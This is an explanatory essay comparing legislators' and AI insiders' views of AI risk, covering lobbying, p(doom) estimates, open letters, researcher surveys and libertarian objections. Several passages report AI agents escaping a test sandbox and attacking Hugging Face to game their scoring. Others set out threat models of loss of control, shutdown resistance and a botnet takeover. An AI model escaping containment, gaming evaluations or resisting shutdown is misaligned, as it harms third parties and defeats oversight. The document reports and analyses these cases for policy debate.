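# How legislators' views of AI risk compare with those of technology insiders, and what direct briefings have changed

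## The groups, the risks and the kinds of evidence

Legislators decide whether to regulate artificial intelligence (AI), and how strictly. Few have time to study the technology, so they rely on what they hear from staff, scientists, campaigners and the many companies that build AI or profit from it. Some leaders of those companies have warned that AI could end human life. Others in the industry, and commentators who distrust regulation on principle, think these warnings are exaggerated. Whether legislators share either view, and whether meeting people who hold one changes their minds, directly affects the laws they pass.

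In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) counted three serious AI bills in the US Congress by early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones. Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January, but their plans are unsettled. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) note that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a select panel on AI to protect their own committees' jurisdiction.

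Much of what Congress hears about AI comes from people with a stake in what it decides. In *Generative Influence*, a study for the advocacy group Public Citizen, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) searched federal lobbying disclosures for mentions of AI, data centres and autonomous vehicles. They found 3,570 lobbyists who had worked on at least one of these in 2025, or 26% of all federal lobbyists, up from 1,332 (11%) in 2022. Many lobbyists serve several clients, so they also counted each pairing of lobbyist and client. Corporations and their trade groups made up 5,016 of the 6,110 pairings, or 82%. Public Citizen campaigns for regulation, and its count is a generous measure of pressure from AI companies, because the same lobbyists also work on other issues and the American Hospital Association counts in the same way as Microsoft.

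The developers' own spending is rising too. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) reports that in the third quarter of 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia spent $2.15 million on federal lobbying, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, a record quarter for each (Nvidia uses a different accounting method, so its figure is not strictly comparable). *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) puts Meta's spending for the same quarter at $5.9 million. Busy offices can find it hard to tell a lobbying visit from a neutral briefing, because lobbyists often present their contacts as education about a fast-moving technology. Sludge (2026) cites academics who think that presenting lobbying as education gives lobbyists an edge over impartial policy groups.

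### The groups

A legislator is an elected or appointed member of a law-making body, such as a member of Congress, a British MP or peer, or a member of a state or devolved legislature. A staffer works for a legislator or a committee, researches issues, meets visitors and drafts text. Staffers could in principle supply the expertise that legislators lack, but there are few of them. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes meetings she held in the UK for the campaign group ControlAI. She says an MP usually has three to five staff, many of them occupied with constituents' problems. Some peers have none. "Policymaker" also covers ministers, officials and local office-holders, so a survey of policymakers may be weak evidence about legislators.

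The other group, the insiders, are the people who build, run or invest in advanced AI systems. They include executives, who answer to boards and investors; researchers; and safety staff, who work to find and reduce the dangers of their own employer's models. Their views differ. At a Senate hearing on 16 May 2023 (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that the government might license models above a certain level of capability. At the same hearing, Christina Montgomery of IBM asked senators to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself.

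By 2026 the division had reached election campaigns. Fortune (2026) described Anthropic and OpenAI as backing opposing sides in the midterms, and put the AI industry's money for super PACs (groups that may spend without limit on elections) at almost $200 million. One of these groups, Leading the Future, got much of its money from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its rival, Public First Action, told CNBC that it planned to spend in 50 to 60 races.

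Techno-libertarian commentators believe that technology should develop with little state control and that regulation usually does more harm than good. Some are investors and therefore also insiders. But many insiders are not techno-libertarians, as Altman's request for licensing suggests, so describing the tech industry as a single anti-regulation bloc would misrepresent both groups.

Legislators differ among themselves at least as much. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Senator Ted Cruz chaired a hearing titled "Winning the AI Race", and Tech Policy Press published the transcript. A legislator who thinks of AI as a race may see the danger as the United States moving too slowly.

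People also move between legislatures and industry. Former senator Kyrsten Sinema and former representative Garret Graves now chair the AI Infrastructure Coalition. Tanglis and O'Grady report that its members include Meta, Microsoft and Google.

### Five risks under one name

"AI risk" can mean at least five things, and each points towards a different kind of law.

Present harms come from systems already in use and include biased decisions, fraud, false claims about real people and the abuse of personal data. Senator Richard Blumenthal opened the May 2023 hearing with a recording of remarks that ChatGPT had written, spoken in a voice that software had cloned from his floor speeches. He went on to propose remedies familiar from consumer protection, including disclosure of known risks, access for independent researchers and liability for harm.

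Job loss is a separate concern, since a system can be accurate and fair and follow instructions, yet still put people out of work. On this concern, Blumenthal spoke of retraining and relocation. The computer scientist Stuart Russell testified to the same subcommittee later in 2023. His *Written Testimony* called employment crucially important but not directly related to the regulation the hearing was meant to address.

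Misuse means deliberately using AI to cause serious harm, such as by making a weapon or attacking a computer network. Russell cited an exercise with students at MIT in which, within an hour, chatbots suggested four potential pandemic pathogens and offered help producing them. He argued that the law should keep any system that gives such guidance off the market.

Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot stop or correct them. In his testimony, Russell gives roughly the following argument for taking it seriously. Developers train a large language model to imitate human writing. People write in pursuit of goals, such as persuading a reader or winning an office, so the model may pick up goals of its own. Nobody understands the model's internal workings well enough to check which goals it has acquired. This is tolerable while the systems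 are weak but becomes dangerous if developers reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), because people would then have to keep power over something more capable than themselves. Definitions of AGI vary, but it usually means AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks; Russell requires it to do so in every relevant dimension. A critic can question several steps of the argument, for instance by doubting that imitation produces lasting goals or that AGI is near. Russell thought in 2023 that several conceptual breakthroughs were still missing. Of the measures now before Congress, the one that most plainly fits this risk is a rule that companies keep a "kill switch" for their models, which AP lists among current proposals.

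Extinction risk is the possibility that AI causes the death of all humans, which might happen through either misuse or loss of control. A person can fear loss of control but doubt that it would kill everyone. Fearing an engineered pandemic, a form of misuse, also doesn't require believing that AI will ever escape human control.

Real events do not always fit these divisions. According to Infobae, autonomous agents from OpenAI escaped the controlled environment of an internal test in July 2026 and broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This was a cyberattack, but it was not a plain case of misuse, since no person had ordered it, and it was not a permanent loss of control either.

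The 2023 hearing shows that two people can both be "worried about AI" but have very different risks in mind. Blumenthal said in his opening remarks that his biggest nightmare was the displacement of millions of workers. Later he quoted an old statement by Altman that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He then suggested that Altman "may have had in mind the effect on" jobs, and asked whether Altman shared that concern.

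The sentence comes from Altman's 2015 blog post *Machine intelligence, part 1*, and is about human extinction, not jobs. In the next sentence, he wrote that other threats, such as an engineered virus, seemed to him more certain to happen but unlikely to destroy every human. At the hearing, though, he answered the question about jobs. He called GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, "a tool, not a creature", and predicted that the jobs of the future would be far better. The psychologist Gary Marcus, another witness, then pointed out that employment was not Altman's worst fear and that Altman had never told the senators what was. When pressed, Altman said his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", but did not mention extinction.

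The senator feared mass unemployment, but Altman was optimistic about jobs. Altman had written about human extinction, which the senator took as a remark about unemployment. According to a commentary in The Japan Times (2023) that noted the mismatch, the senators seemed to go along with Altman's account. In a survey, both men would have said that AI worried them, even though they feared different things.

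### The 2023 statement on extinction risk

Two weeks later, Altman signed a much blunter statement. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research and advocacy organisation, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which reads, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." According to its preamble, experts found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and a public list of signatories would let them see how many others shared that concern.

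The signatories included the chief executives of three leading developers: Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also signed. Both had won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and they were the two most cited computer scientists, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The organisation confirmed signatures by email or personal contact and noted that leaders from Meta had not signed. Roose (2023) counted more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*. At least one sitting legislator, US congressman Ted Lieu, signed.

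Campaigners have relied on the sentence ever since, and García Martínez describes showing parliamentarians the list of names. But the sentence commits its signatories to very little. It gives no probability or date, does not say how extinction would happen, and does not propose any particular law. A signatory could think the chance of extinction is one in a thousand or one in two. The list also records only who agreed to sign, so it does not show what share of the field would have refused.

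Some readers suspected that the warning was a sales pitch, because saying a product might end the world implies that it is powerful. The Los Angeles Times (2023) raised this possibility on the day of publication, and García Martínez has heard it from parliamentarians. She replies that the warning also comes from scientists, including Hinton, who left Google to speak freely. That is a fair answer about the scientists, but it doesn't show that the executives are sincere. Altman's 2015 post is better evidence of his sincerity, because he published it years before OpenAI had a chatbot to sell.

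### Three kinds of evidence on legislators

Researchers and campaigners cannot directly observe what legislators believe about AI, so they have relied on anonymous surveys, public statements and accounts of private meetings.

In an anonymous survey, many people answer the same question, and they can be candid without political consequences. Of the three kinds of evidence, only a survey can show what percentage of a whole legislature holds a view, provided that enough members reply. But the results depend on the wording, and "Are you concerned about AI?" would not have shown how Blumenthal's views differed from Altman's. A legislator's office may also have a staffer fill in the form.

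Public statements include speeches, questions at hearings, signatures and bills. They have a name and date attached, anyone can check them, and legislators take some risk in making them. But they show the position a legislator has chosen to take before voters, donors and party leaders. Lau and colleagues report that in November 2026 more than half of American voters told an NBC exit poll that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. After that result, members of Congress have good reason to sound worried about AI whatever they privately think. Silence is even harder to interpret, since it can mean disagreement, caution or other priorities.

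Accounts of private meetings can show the reasoning behind a view. One parliamentarian told García Martínez and her colleagues that if a company were developing a system with unacceptable risks, its board would stop it. Hardly any survey designers would have thought to ask about that belief, yet it could determine whether someone sees a need for law at all. But the person who describes the meeting usually ran it and wanted something from it. García Martínez also acknowledges that parliamentarians are polite and will not tell a visitor that her argument is stupid. She therefore gives more weight to what they do afterwards, such as introducing a colleague or backing the campaign in public. This is sensible, but it means relying on public evidence again, with the same doubts about motive.

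All three kinds can suffer from selection bias, the error that arises when the people who answer a survey or accept a meeting differ from those who do not. In a hypothetical parliament of 600 members, 100 worry about extinction and 500 do not. If 30% of the worried members and 6% of the others answer a survey on AI, 30 people from each group reply. The survey's estimate would be that half the parliament is worried, when the true figure is about 17%. Surveying ten such parliaments would produce the same error, despite the larger sample.

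Evidence from meetings is probably biased in the same direction. García Martínez first approached parliamentarians who already had an interest in AI, and only later wrote to others without an introduction. More of them agreed to meet than she had expected, which widened the group, but it still left out everyone who never replied.

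## What AI developers and techno-libertarian commentators believe

Insiders who worry about AI often estimate p(doom), the probability that AI leads to catastrophe. Scribner (2026) noted in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that questions about p(doom) multiplied in September 2026 after warnings from Anthropic researchers. The estimates are hard to compare because each speaker chooses which catastrophe to count and by what date.

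### Probabilities of catastrophe

Evan Hubinger leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic. (Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.) In a post on X that month, quoted by The Indian Express, he wrote, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", followed by "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade", which means by around 2036. He included his colleagues in the first statement but gave the probability only as his own view.

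The figure changed as journalists repeated it. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports it correctly in the body, but the summary at the top credits it to several researchers and shortens the deadline to "this decade". Sanger and Volz's *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers* opens with "maybe a 10 percent chance of the end of civilization", which is a different event. A staffer who read only the top of either article would have seen a claim Hubinger didn't make. The earlier deadline seems to come from Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic prompted Hubinger's post. Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, but he gave no probability.

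Other insiders have given higher estimates. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI risk, published video interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the chance of human extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10% and called that absurdly high. These interviews can't show what laboratory staff think on average. Palisade admits that it found people through its own contacts, that those with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview, and that safety teams are over-represented.

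The estimates of Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher formerly at OpenAI, show how much p(doom) depends on which outcome is meant. In a 2023 post, *My views on "doom"*, he put the chance that AI takes over at 22%. He gave a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly spoils its future in the same period. Any of the three could be quoted as his p(doom). *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that by September 2026 he saw "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". That sounds more alarmed, but it includes no probability to compare with his earlier estimates.

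| Who and when | Estimate | Event | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, 2026 | over 10% | AI kills all humans | the next decade |
| Nanda, 2026 | at least 10% | human extinction | none reported |
| Irving, 2026 | about 50% | human extinction | none reported |
| Amodei, 2025 | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none given |
| Christiano, 2023 | 20% | most humans die | ten years after powerful AI arrives |
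| Christiano, 2023 | 46% | humanity irreversibly spoils its future | ten years after powerful AI arrives |

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the figure in the table at an Axios event in September 2025. In a 2023 podcast interview with Logan Bartlett, he put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation at 10% to 25%. Neither figure is an estimate of the chance of human extinction.

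More recently, in his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) criticises people who picture AI development as a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the size of the risk depends on how developers build AI and how societies govern it, and that the right choices can make the risk very small. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) replies that Amodei has to take this position because no other would justify Anthropic's strategy of making AI safer by building it.

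Amodei is right that a single number depends on an unstated assumption about what people will do. But a forecaster can average over the choices people are likely to make, which is presumably how he reached 25%. A legislator deciding how to vote on a bill needs two estimates, one of the risk with the law and one without it, and none of the figures in the table separates the two.

### What the July letter and Amodei's essays ask for

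Policy requests are easier to compare than probability estimates. In July 2026, employees of the leading developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that had 1,171 signatures at one count and more than 1,300 at a later one. The signatories include Amodei; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI's chief scientist; and Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer.

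The signatories say the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research. They argue that if AI systems build better AI systems, progress could accelerate until people can no longer understand or control the results. Society might then want to buy time, but each company and country is under competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody yet has the technical and governance tools to slow everyone at once. The signatories therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

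Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a standard problem in game theory. Two laboratories would both prefer a joint slowdown to a race, but each does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and end up worse off than if they had agreed to slow down. An enforceable agreement would solve this. SMARTmania reports that Irving thinks the companies exaggerate how far this is purely a coordination problem, and that they could stop unilaterally.

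*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes a letter requesting tools that governments could use if a slowdown became necessary. The letter does not mention extinction or ask anyone to slow down now, which allowed people with quite different fears to sign it. In the comments beside the signatures, Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race" and said that survival requires coordination. Laura Weidinger of Google wrote that if AI is going to be as transformational as electricity, society should introduce it deliberately.

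The signatures are also a poor substitute for a survey of lab staff. *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved on 28 July, has 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employees account for 533 (47%), OpenAI's for 330, Google's for 191 and Meta's for 62. Google and Meta each employ tens of thousands of people, most of whom don't work on advanced AI, so these counts don't show what share of AI staff support the letter. The letter also wasn't solely an employee effort. Sam Altman said OpenAI helped shape its wording, according to Axios, and thezvi notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it as companies.

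The letter shows that very senior people at competing companies will sign a warning about losing control of their own products. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed partly to create "common knowledge". He meant that the signatories now know their rivals share the concern, and know that their rivals know this too.

Amodei went further in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models' capabilities. He gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Second, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. He thought the attack was easy to dismiss because nobody was hurt, but argued that a more capable swarm of agents with the same faults could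 have done catastrophic damage. He feared that within six to twelve months such a swarm might take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

He proposed three steps. First, each developer would give independent evaluators the same access as an employee, so they could check whether the company keeps its safety promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. Finally, the United States and its allies would seek agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Altman promised to match that commitment and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind linked the essay to his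 own plan for a standards body that would test models before release and might one day coordinate a slowdown.

Amodei still opposes a halt. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when people first proposed one, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of strong ones. He argues that current models show both how alignment works and how it fails, so an extra year or two would now be worth having. In November he called stopping or pausing infeasible and undesirable. He outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing.

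### What published researchers believe

The research group AI Impacts has tried to survey a whole field, not just the executives and letter-writers who chose to speak. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes the fourth round of its survey, which researchers answered in December 2024 and AI Impacts published in September 2026. The group sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at six leading AI conferences and journals. It received 2,052 replies, about 10%, and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

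Survey respondents estimated how likely it is that future advances in AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier. The mean was higher, at 18.3%, because a minority gave very large numbers. AI Impacts also pooled answers from 1,489 people to three versions of the question. Of these people, 51% gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%.

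These figures measure something broader than Hubinger's. They include futures in which people survive but permanently lose power, and the general question has no deadline. Someone who gave 10% might think extinction itself very unlikely.

In the latest survey, respondents gave a 50% chance that machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2042. That date was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. But when respondents were asked when AI could automate every occupation, the date was 2098. AI Impacts cannot fully explain the 56-year gap between the answers to two questions that sound almost equivalent. Anyone who quotes 2042 as the experts' date for AGI should probably mention 2098 as well.

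The response rate limits what these results can show. If everyone who ignored the invitation would have given less than 10%, only about 5% of those invited hold the view that 51% of respondents expressed. If they would all have given more, the share is about 95%. Neither extreme is plausible, but the survey alone is not enough to determine the true share. AI Impacts' *FAQ* maintains that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the survey's methods.

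The survey is also a limited guide to what insiders think, because its sample consists of published researchers, many of them at universities. AI Impacts believes it under-represents staff at the leading companies, which publish less than they used to. The answers were also well over a year old when published, so they predate the faster progress and the incidents that changed Amodei's mind. Portfolio cites a separate expert panel whose median member expects much less progress than the heads of leading laboratories do. Published researchers may therefore be less alarmed than insiders, or at least less impressed by AI's progress.

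They also don't agree on policy. Asked what global pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. A much larger share, 72%, supported more safety research. Asked about dangers over the next thirty years, 83% had substantial or extreme concern about AI spreading false information, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. In another study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when answering in their own words. Someone who worries more about deepfakes day to day may still give extinction a 10% chance.

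### Insiders who discount the alarm

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, has long argued that large language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. A model writes its answer in small pieces called tokens. One version of his argument assumes that each token has an independent probability *e* of taking the answer off course, and that the model cannot recover. An answer of *n* tokens then stays correct with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. With an error rate of 1%, an answer of 200 tokens would be right only about 13% of the time, and longer ones would almost always fail.

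The formula is correct, but its assumptions no longer fit well. Current models can check their work and go back, so a mistake need not be final. The Los Angeles Times reports that by September 2026 people were using AI to answer mathematical problems that had been open for decades. Such answers require long chains of reasoning. LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) makes a broader argument, that a capable machine needs an internal model of how the world works so that it can plan and predict the results of its actions, and that learning to predict text does not supply one. Many researchers still share some of this doubt. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports a small October 2026 poll of 103 published AI researchers, in which 52% thought that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough and 22% thought it had already arrived.

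LeCun's other objection is that people wrongly associate intelligence with a wish to dominate. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that evolution gave humans that wish because they competed to survive, and that a machine would have it only if someone built it in. Stuart Russell replies that even without a survival instinct, a robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to resist being switched off, because it couldn't then fetch the coffee. The Hugging Face attack is some evidence for Russell's view. According to the investigation by METR and Redwood Research that SMARTmania summarises, the agents attacked mainly to learn how their test was scored and to game it, so the goal of getting a good mark was enough to lead to an attack. But it doesn't follow that such systems would pursue power over years, which the worst scenarios usually require.

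Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024) for releasing models that anyone can download and modify. He wrote that this allows more people to inspect a model and find its faults, and prevents any single company from controlling it. He expected bad actors to have access too, but thought that larger institutions with more computing power could hold them in check. He was more cautious in *Personal Superintelligence* (2025), where he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released.

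The open approach still has many supporters. Simon Willison, a software developer, describes a July 2026 letter in favour of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Anthropic did not sign it. The company replied three days later that it had never advocated banning such models, but it stressed the danger of cyberattacks and biological attacks. Zuckerberg's argument works only if defence is about as easy as attack. This may be true for software, where one patch can protect millions of computers. It looks much less likely for an engineered virus, which one group could release in a day and everyone else would need months to vaccinate against. A developer also cannot recall an open model after discovering that it is dangerous.

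### The techno-libertarian case

Techno-libertarian commentators add political arguments to the technical ones. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, makes this case most forcefully in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and that deaths an AI could have prevented, had it been allowed to exist, are "a form of murder". He lists "existential risk" and "tech ethics" among the ideas that he thinks have demoralised society for decades.

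Delaying advanced AI does have a downside, and Amodei agrees. He writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose advanced AI would prevent 10 million of those deaths. A year's delay would then save more lives in expectation than it lost if it cut the chance of extinction by more than 0.125 percentage points, which is 10 million divided by the roughly eight billion people alive. Even if AI could prevent every death, the threshold would be 0.75 points.

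That is a low bar for anyone who accepts an estimate like Hubinger's. But the calculation assumes that delay makes AI safer, and it might not. If careful companies slow down and careless ones overtake them, the risk goes up and the patients still die. To answer Andreessen well, people who favor delay therefore have to explain what they would do with the extra time and who else would have to slow down. Amodei's essay tries to answer both questions, with alignment research for the first and coordination for the second, though his critics can fairly object that the coordination doesn't exist yet.

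Andreessen would reject the probabilities themselves. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), he complains that people who predict extinction offer no testable hypothesis. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst, made a more general argument on similar grounds in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), saying that governments should allow experiments with new technology by default and deal with problems if they appear. He argues that basing policy on hypothetical worst cases prevents the best outcomes from ever happening.

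This is a good rule for most inventions, because societies can survive most mistakes and learn from them. Extinction is the exception, since nobody would be left to learn. Thierer himself allows restrictions where someone makes a compelling case that an invention would cause serious harm, so the disagreement is about how strong the evidence has to be. To show how little Washington is doing about AI, Sanger and Volz recall Dick Cheney's "1 percent doctrine" after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which held that a government must act on even a remote risk if the consequences would be terrible enough. A techno-libertarian could use the same example, because that thinking also helped lead the United States into Iraq to look for weapons that did not exist. The evidence is better than it was in 2023, because the Hugging Face attack supports the claim that agents can act outside their instructions.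 It falls far short of showing that they could kill everyone.

The charge of regulatory capture is that established companies shape rules to keep out competitors. Andreessen borrows a story from the economist Bruce Yandle about laws that banned Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because they could then sell illegally without competition. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists are sincere safety campaigners, and the bootleggers are chief executives who want a government-protected cartel. In October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who served as President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic on X of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

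This charge has some force against particular proposals, but not against regulation as such. A firm trying to shut out start-ups would want expensive duties for everyone, but according to Lawfare, Amodei has repeatedly urged lawmakers to reduce the burden on smaller companies that do not work at the frontier. However, The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his proposal that companies set standards together while they wait for laws, and standards written by the current leaders could easily suit them. An agreement among competitors to slow down might also break US antitrust law. Companies can also capture a government by blocking rules. Michael Garcia, a former official at the US cybersecurity agency, told Sanger and Volz that technology executives phone the president about policies they dislike, and that the policies are then changed or dropped.

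The last argument is that if a government decides who may train large models, it controls a technology that could be used for surveillance, censorship and war. This fear has some basis, because some people who worry about extinction have discussed drastic remedies. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered whether a civilisation with very destructive technology might need constant surveillance of everyone to survive. Thierer has criticised such thinking and warned that global control of computing could itself be a grave danger.

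This argument is weak against independent safety audits, which resemble what banks and airlines already accept, but much stronger against a global slowdown, because somebody would have to monitor data centres and chips to verify that no country was secretly training a forbidden model. Supporters of regulation can answer that leaving AI alone doesn't disperse power either, because if a few companies build superintelligence, they will have more power than most states and voters will not be able to remove them. This is probably the best reply, but it only persuades people who believe that superintelligence is coming.

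The super PAC Leading the Future promotes some of these views in elections. It started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, chiefly from Andreessen Horowitz and from OpenAI's Greg Brockman and his wife Anna. It favours one national framework for AI over separate state laws. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member running for Congress, who had sponsored the RAISE Act, a state safety law for developers of the most advanced models. Targeting him could discourage other candidates from sponsoring similar bills.

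The group's funding makes it harder to say what OpenAI believes. Brockman pays for a campaign against state regulators, while the company's chief scientist and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, have signed *Pacing the Frontier*. In September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements, according to The Indian Express. That is compatible with Brockman's position if the national law is mild and overrides stricter state laws. Amodei, by contrast, opposes broad federal pre-emption, as thezvi notes, so the two companies could both call for a federal law but want very different ones.

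### Are the warnings marketing?

According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, some readers saw Amodei's September essay as a ploy ahead of a stock market listing, while others saw it as a proposal that is nowhere near enough. Sacks told Fox News that Coxon's warning was part of a coordinated media operation "designed to scare the public". Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, blamed the cybersecurity industry for the new fear.

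If the warnings are advertising, we would expect them to come from people who stand to profit, at times when the company wants attention. We would also expect them to require little sacrifice from the people making them and to sound more frightening in public than in private.

Several facts are consistent with the suspicion that AI companies' warnings serve their commercial interests. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Anthropic had confidentially filed a draft prospectus, and The Indian Express mentions a possible valuation of $2 trillion. An earlier Amodei essay, from January 2026, warned of what Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) called "civilization-level damage" from superhuman AI, and Quartz read that essay as partly a positioning statement. Amodei also promises that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice the companies' commercial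 advantage. Some of the people giving warnings acknowledge the conflict of interest. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told Palisade's interviewers that viewers should be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her.

The history fits less well with the claim that AI companies want to frighten the public. Altman's blog post dates from 2015, and Amodei was working on AI safety by 2016, years before he co-founded Anthropic. A company that wanted its staff to frighten the public would not try to silence them, yet in 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a letter complaining that confidentiality agreements blocked their warnings, The Hill reported.

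One of the thirteen, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI when he left the company that year, although he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not take the shares back, but he did not know that when he refused. It is hard to see what commercial motive he had for his warnings. Coxon's account also contradicts the last prediction. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he says that executives and senior researchers soften their language for the press and express more fear in private. This is only one person's account, but he was in a position to hear them.

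Some executives have also accepted disadvantages for their companies. Anthropic volunteered to be examined by independent evaluators with an employee's access, who could find and report embarrassing failures. Kommersant's *Politico* reports that Altman said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because of safety concerns. Companies postpone listings for many reasons and may prefer to give an admirable one, so his statement is weaker evidence than Kokotajlo's shares.

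The marketing theory therefore explains some of the timing and wording of executives' statements, but it hardly explains why employees resigned or risked their savings. The people who make the charge deserve the same scepticism. Sacks and Andreessen invest in technology companies and Huang sells them chips, so all three could lose money if governments slowed AI down.

The warnings can be sincere and still be wrong. People who expect AI to become enormously powerful are more likely to take jobs building it, and they then work among others who expect the same. A thousand of them agreeing is better evidence than one person's view, but much weaker evidence than a thousand people reaching that view independently.

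## What surveys of legislators and their staff have found

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times and received about 2,000 replies in the latest round. Surveys of legislators are fewer and much smaller, and two of the most careful surveys of US officials began before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. They show that most of the officials who replied wanted some regulation of AI and that many felt poorly informed about it. Hardly anyone has asked legislators whether they share the fears of people like Hubinger and Amodei, so the surveys show much less about that.

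### State legislators before ChatGPT

The most detailed survey of legislators appears in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026). In December 2021, the three political scientists emailed a three-to-five-minute questionnaire to 7,355 state legislators, nearly everyone then in office. They received replies from 129 offices in 44 states, a response rate of about 2%. Nobody from California or Texas, the two most populous states, took part. Staffers could answer for their legislators, so the results are better evidence of offices' views than of legislators' own.

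The questionnaire opened with a definition of AI and examples such as identifying people in photos, diagnosing skin cancer and blocking spam, so respondents in early 2022 were probably thinking of software that does one narrow job. The survey is a useful record of opinion before the current debate started, but a poor guide to what legislators now think about agents like the ones that attacked Hugging Face.

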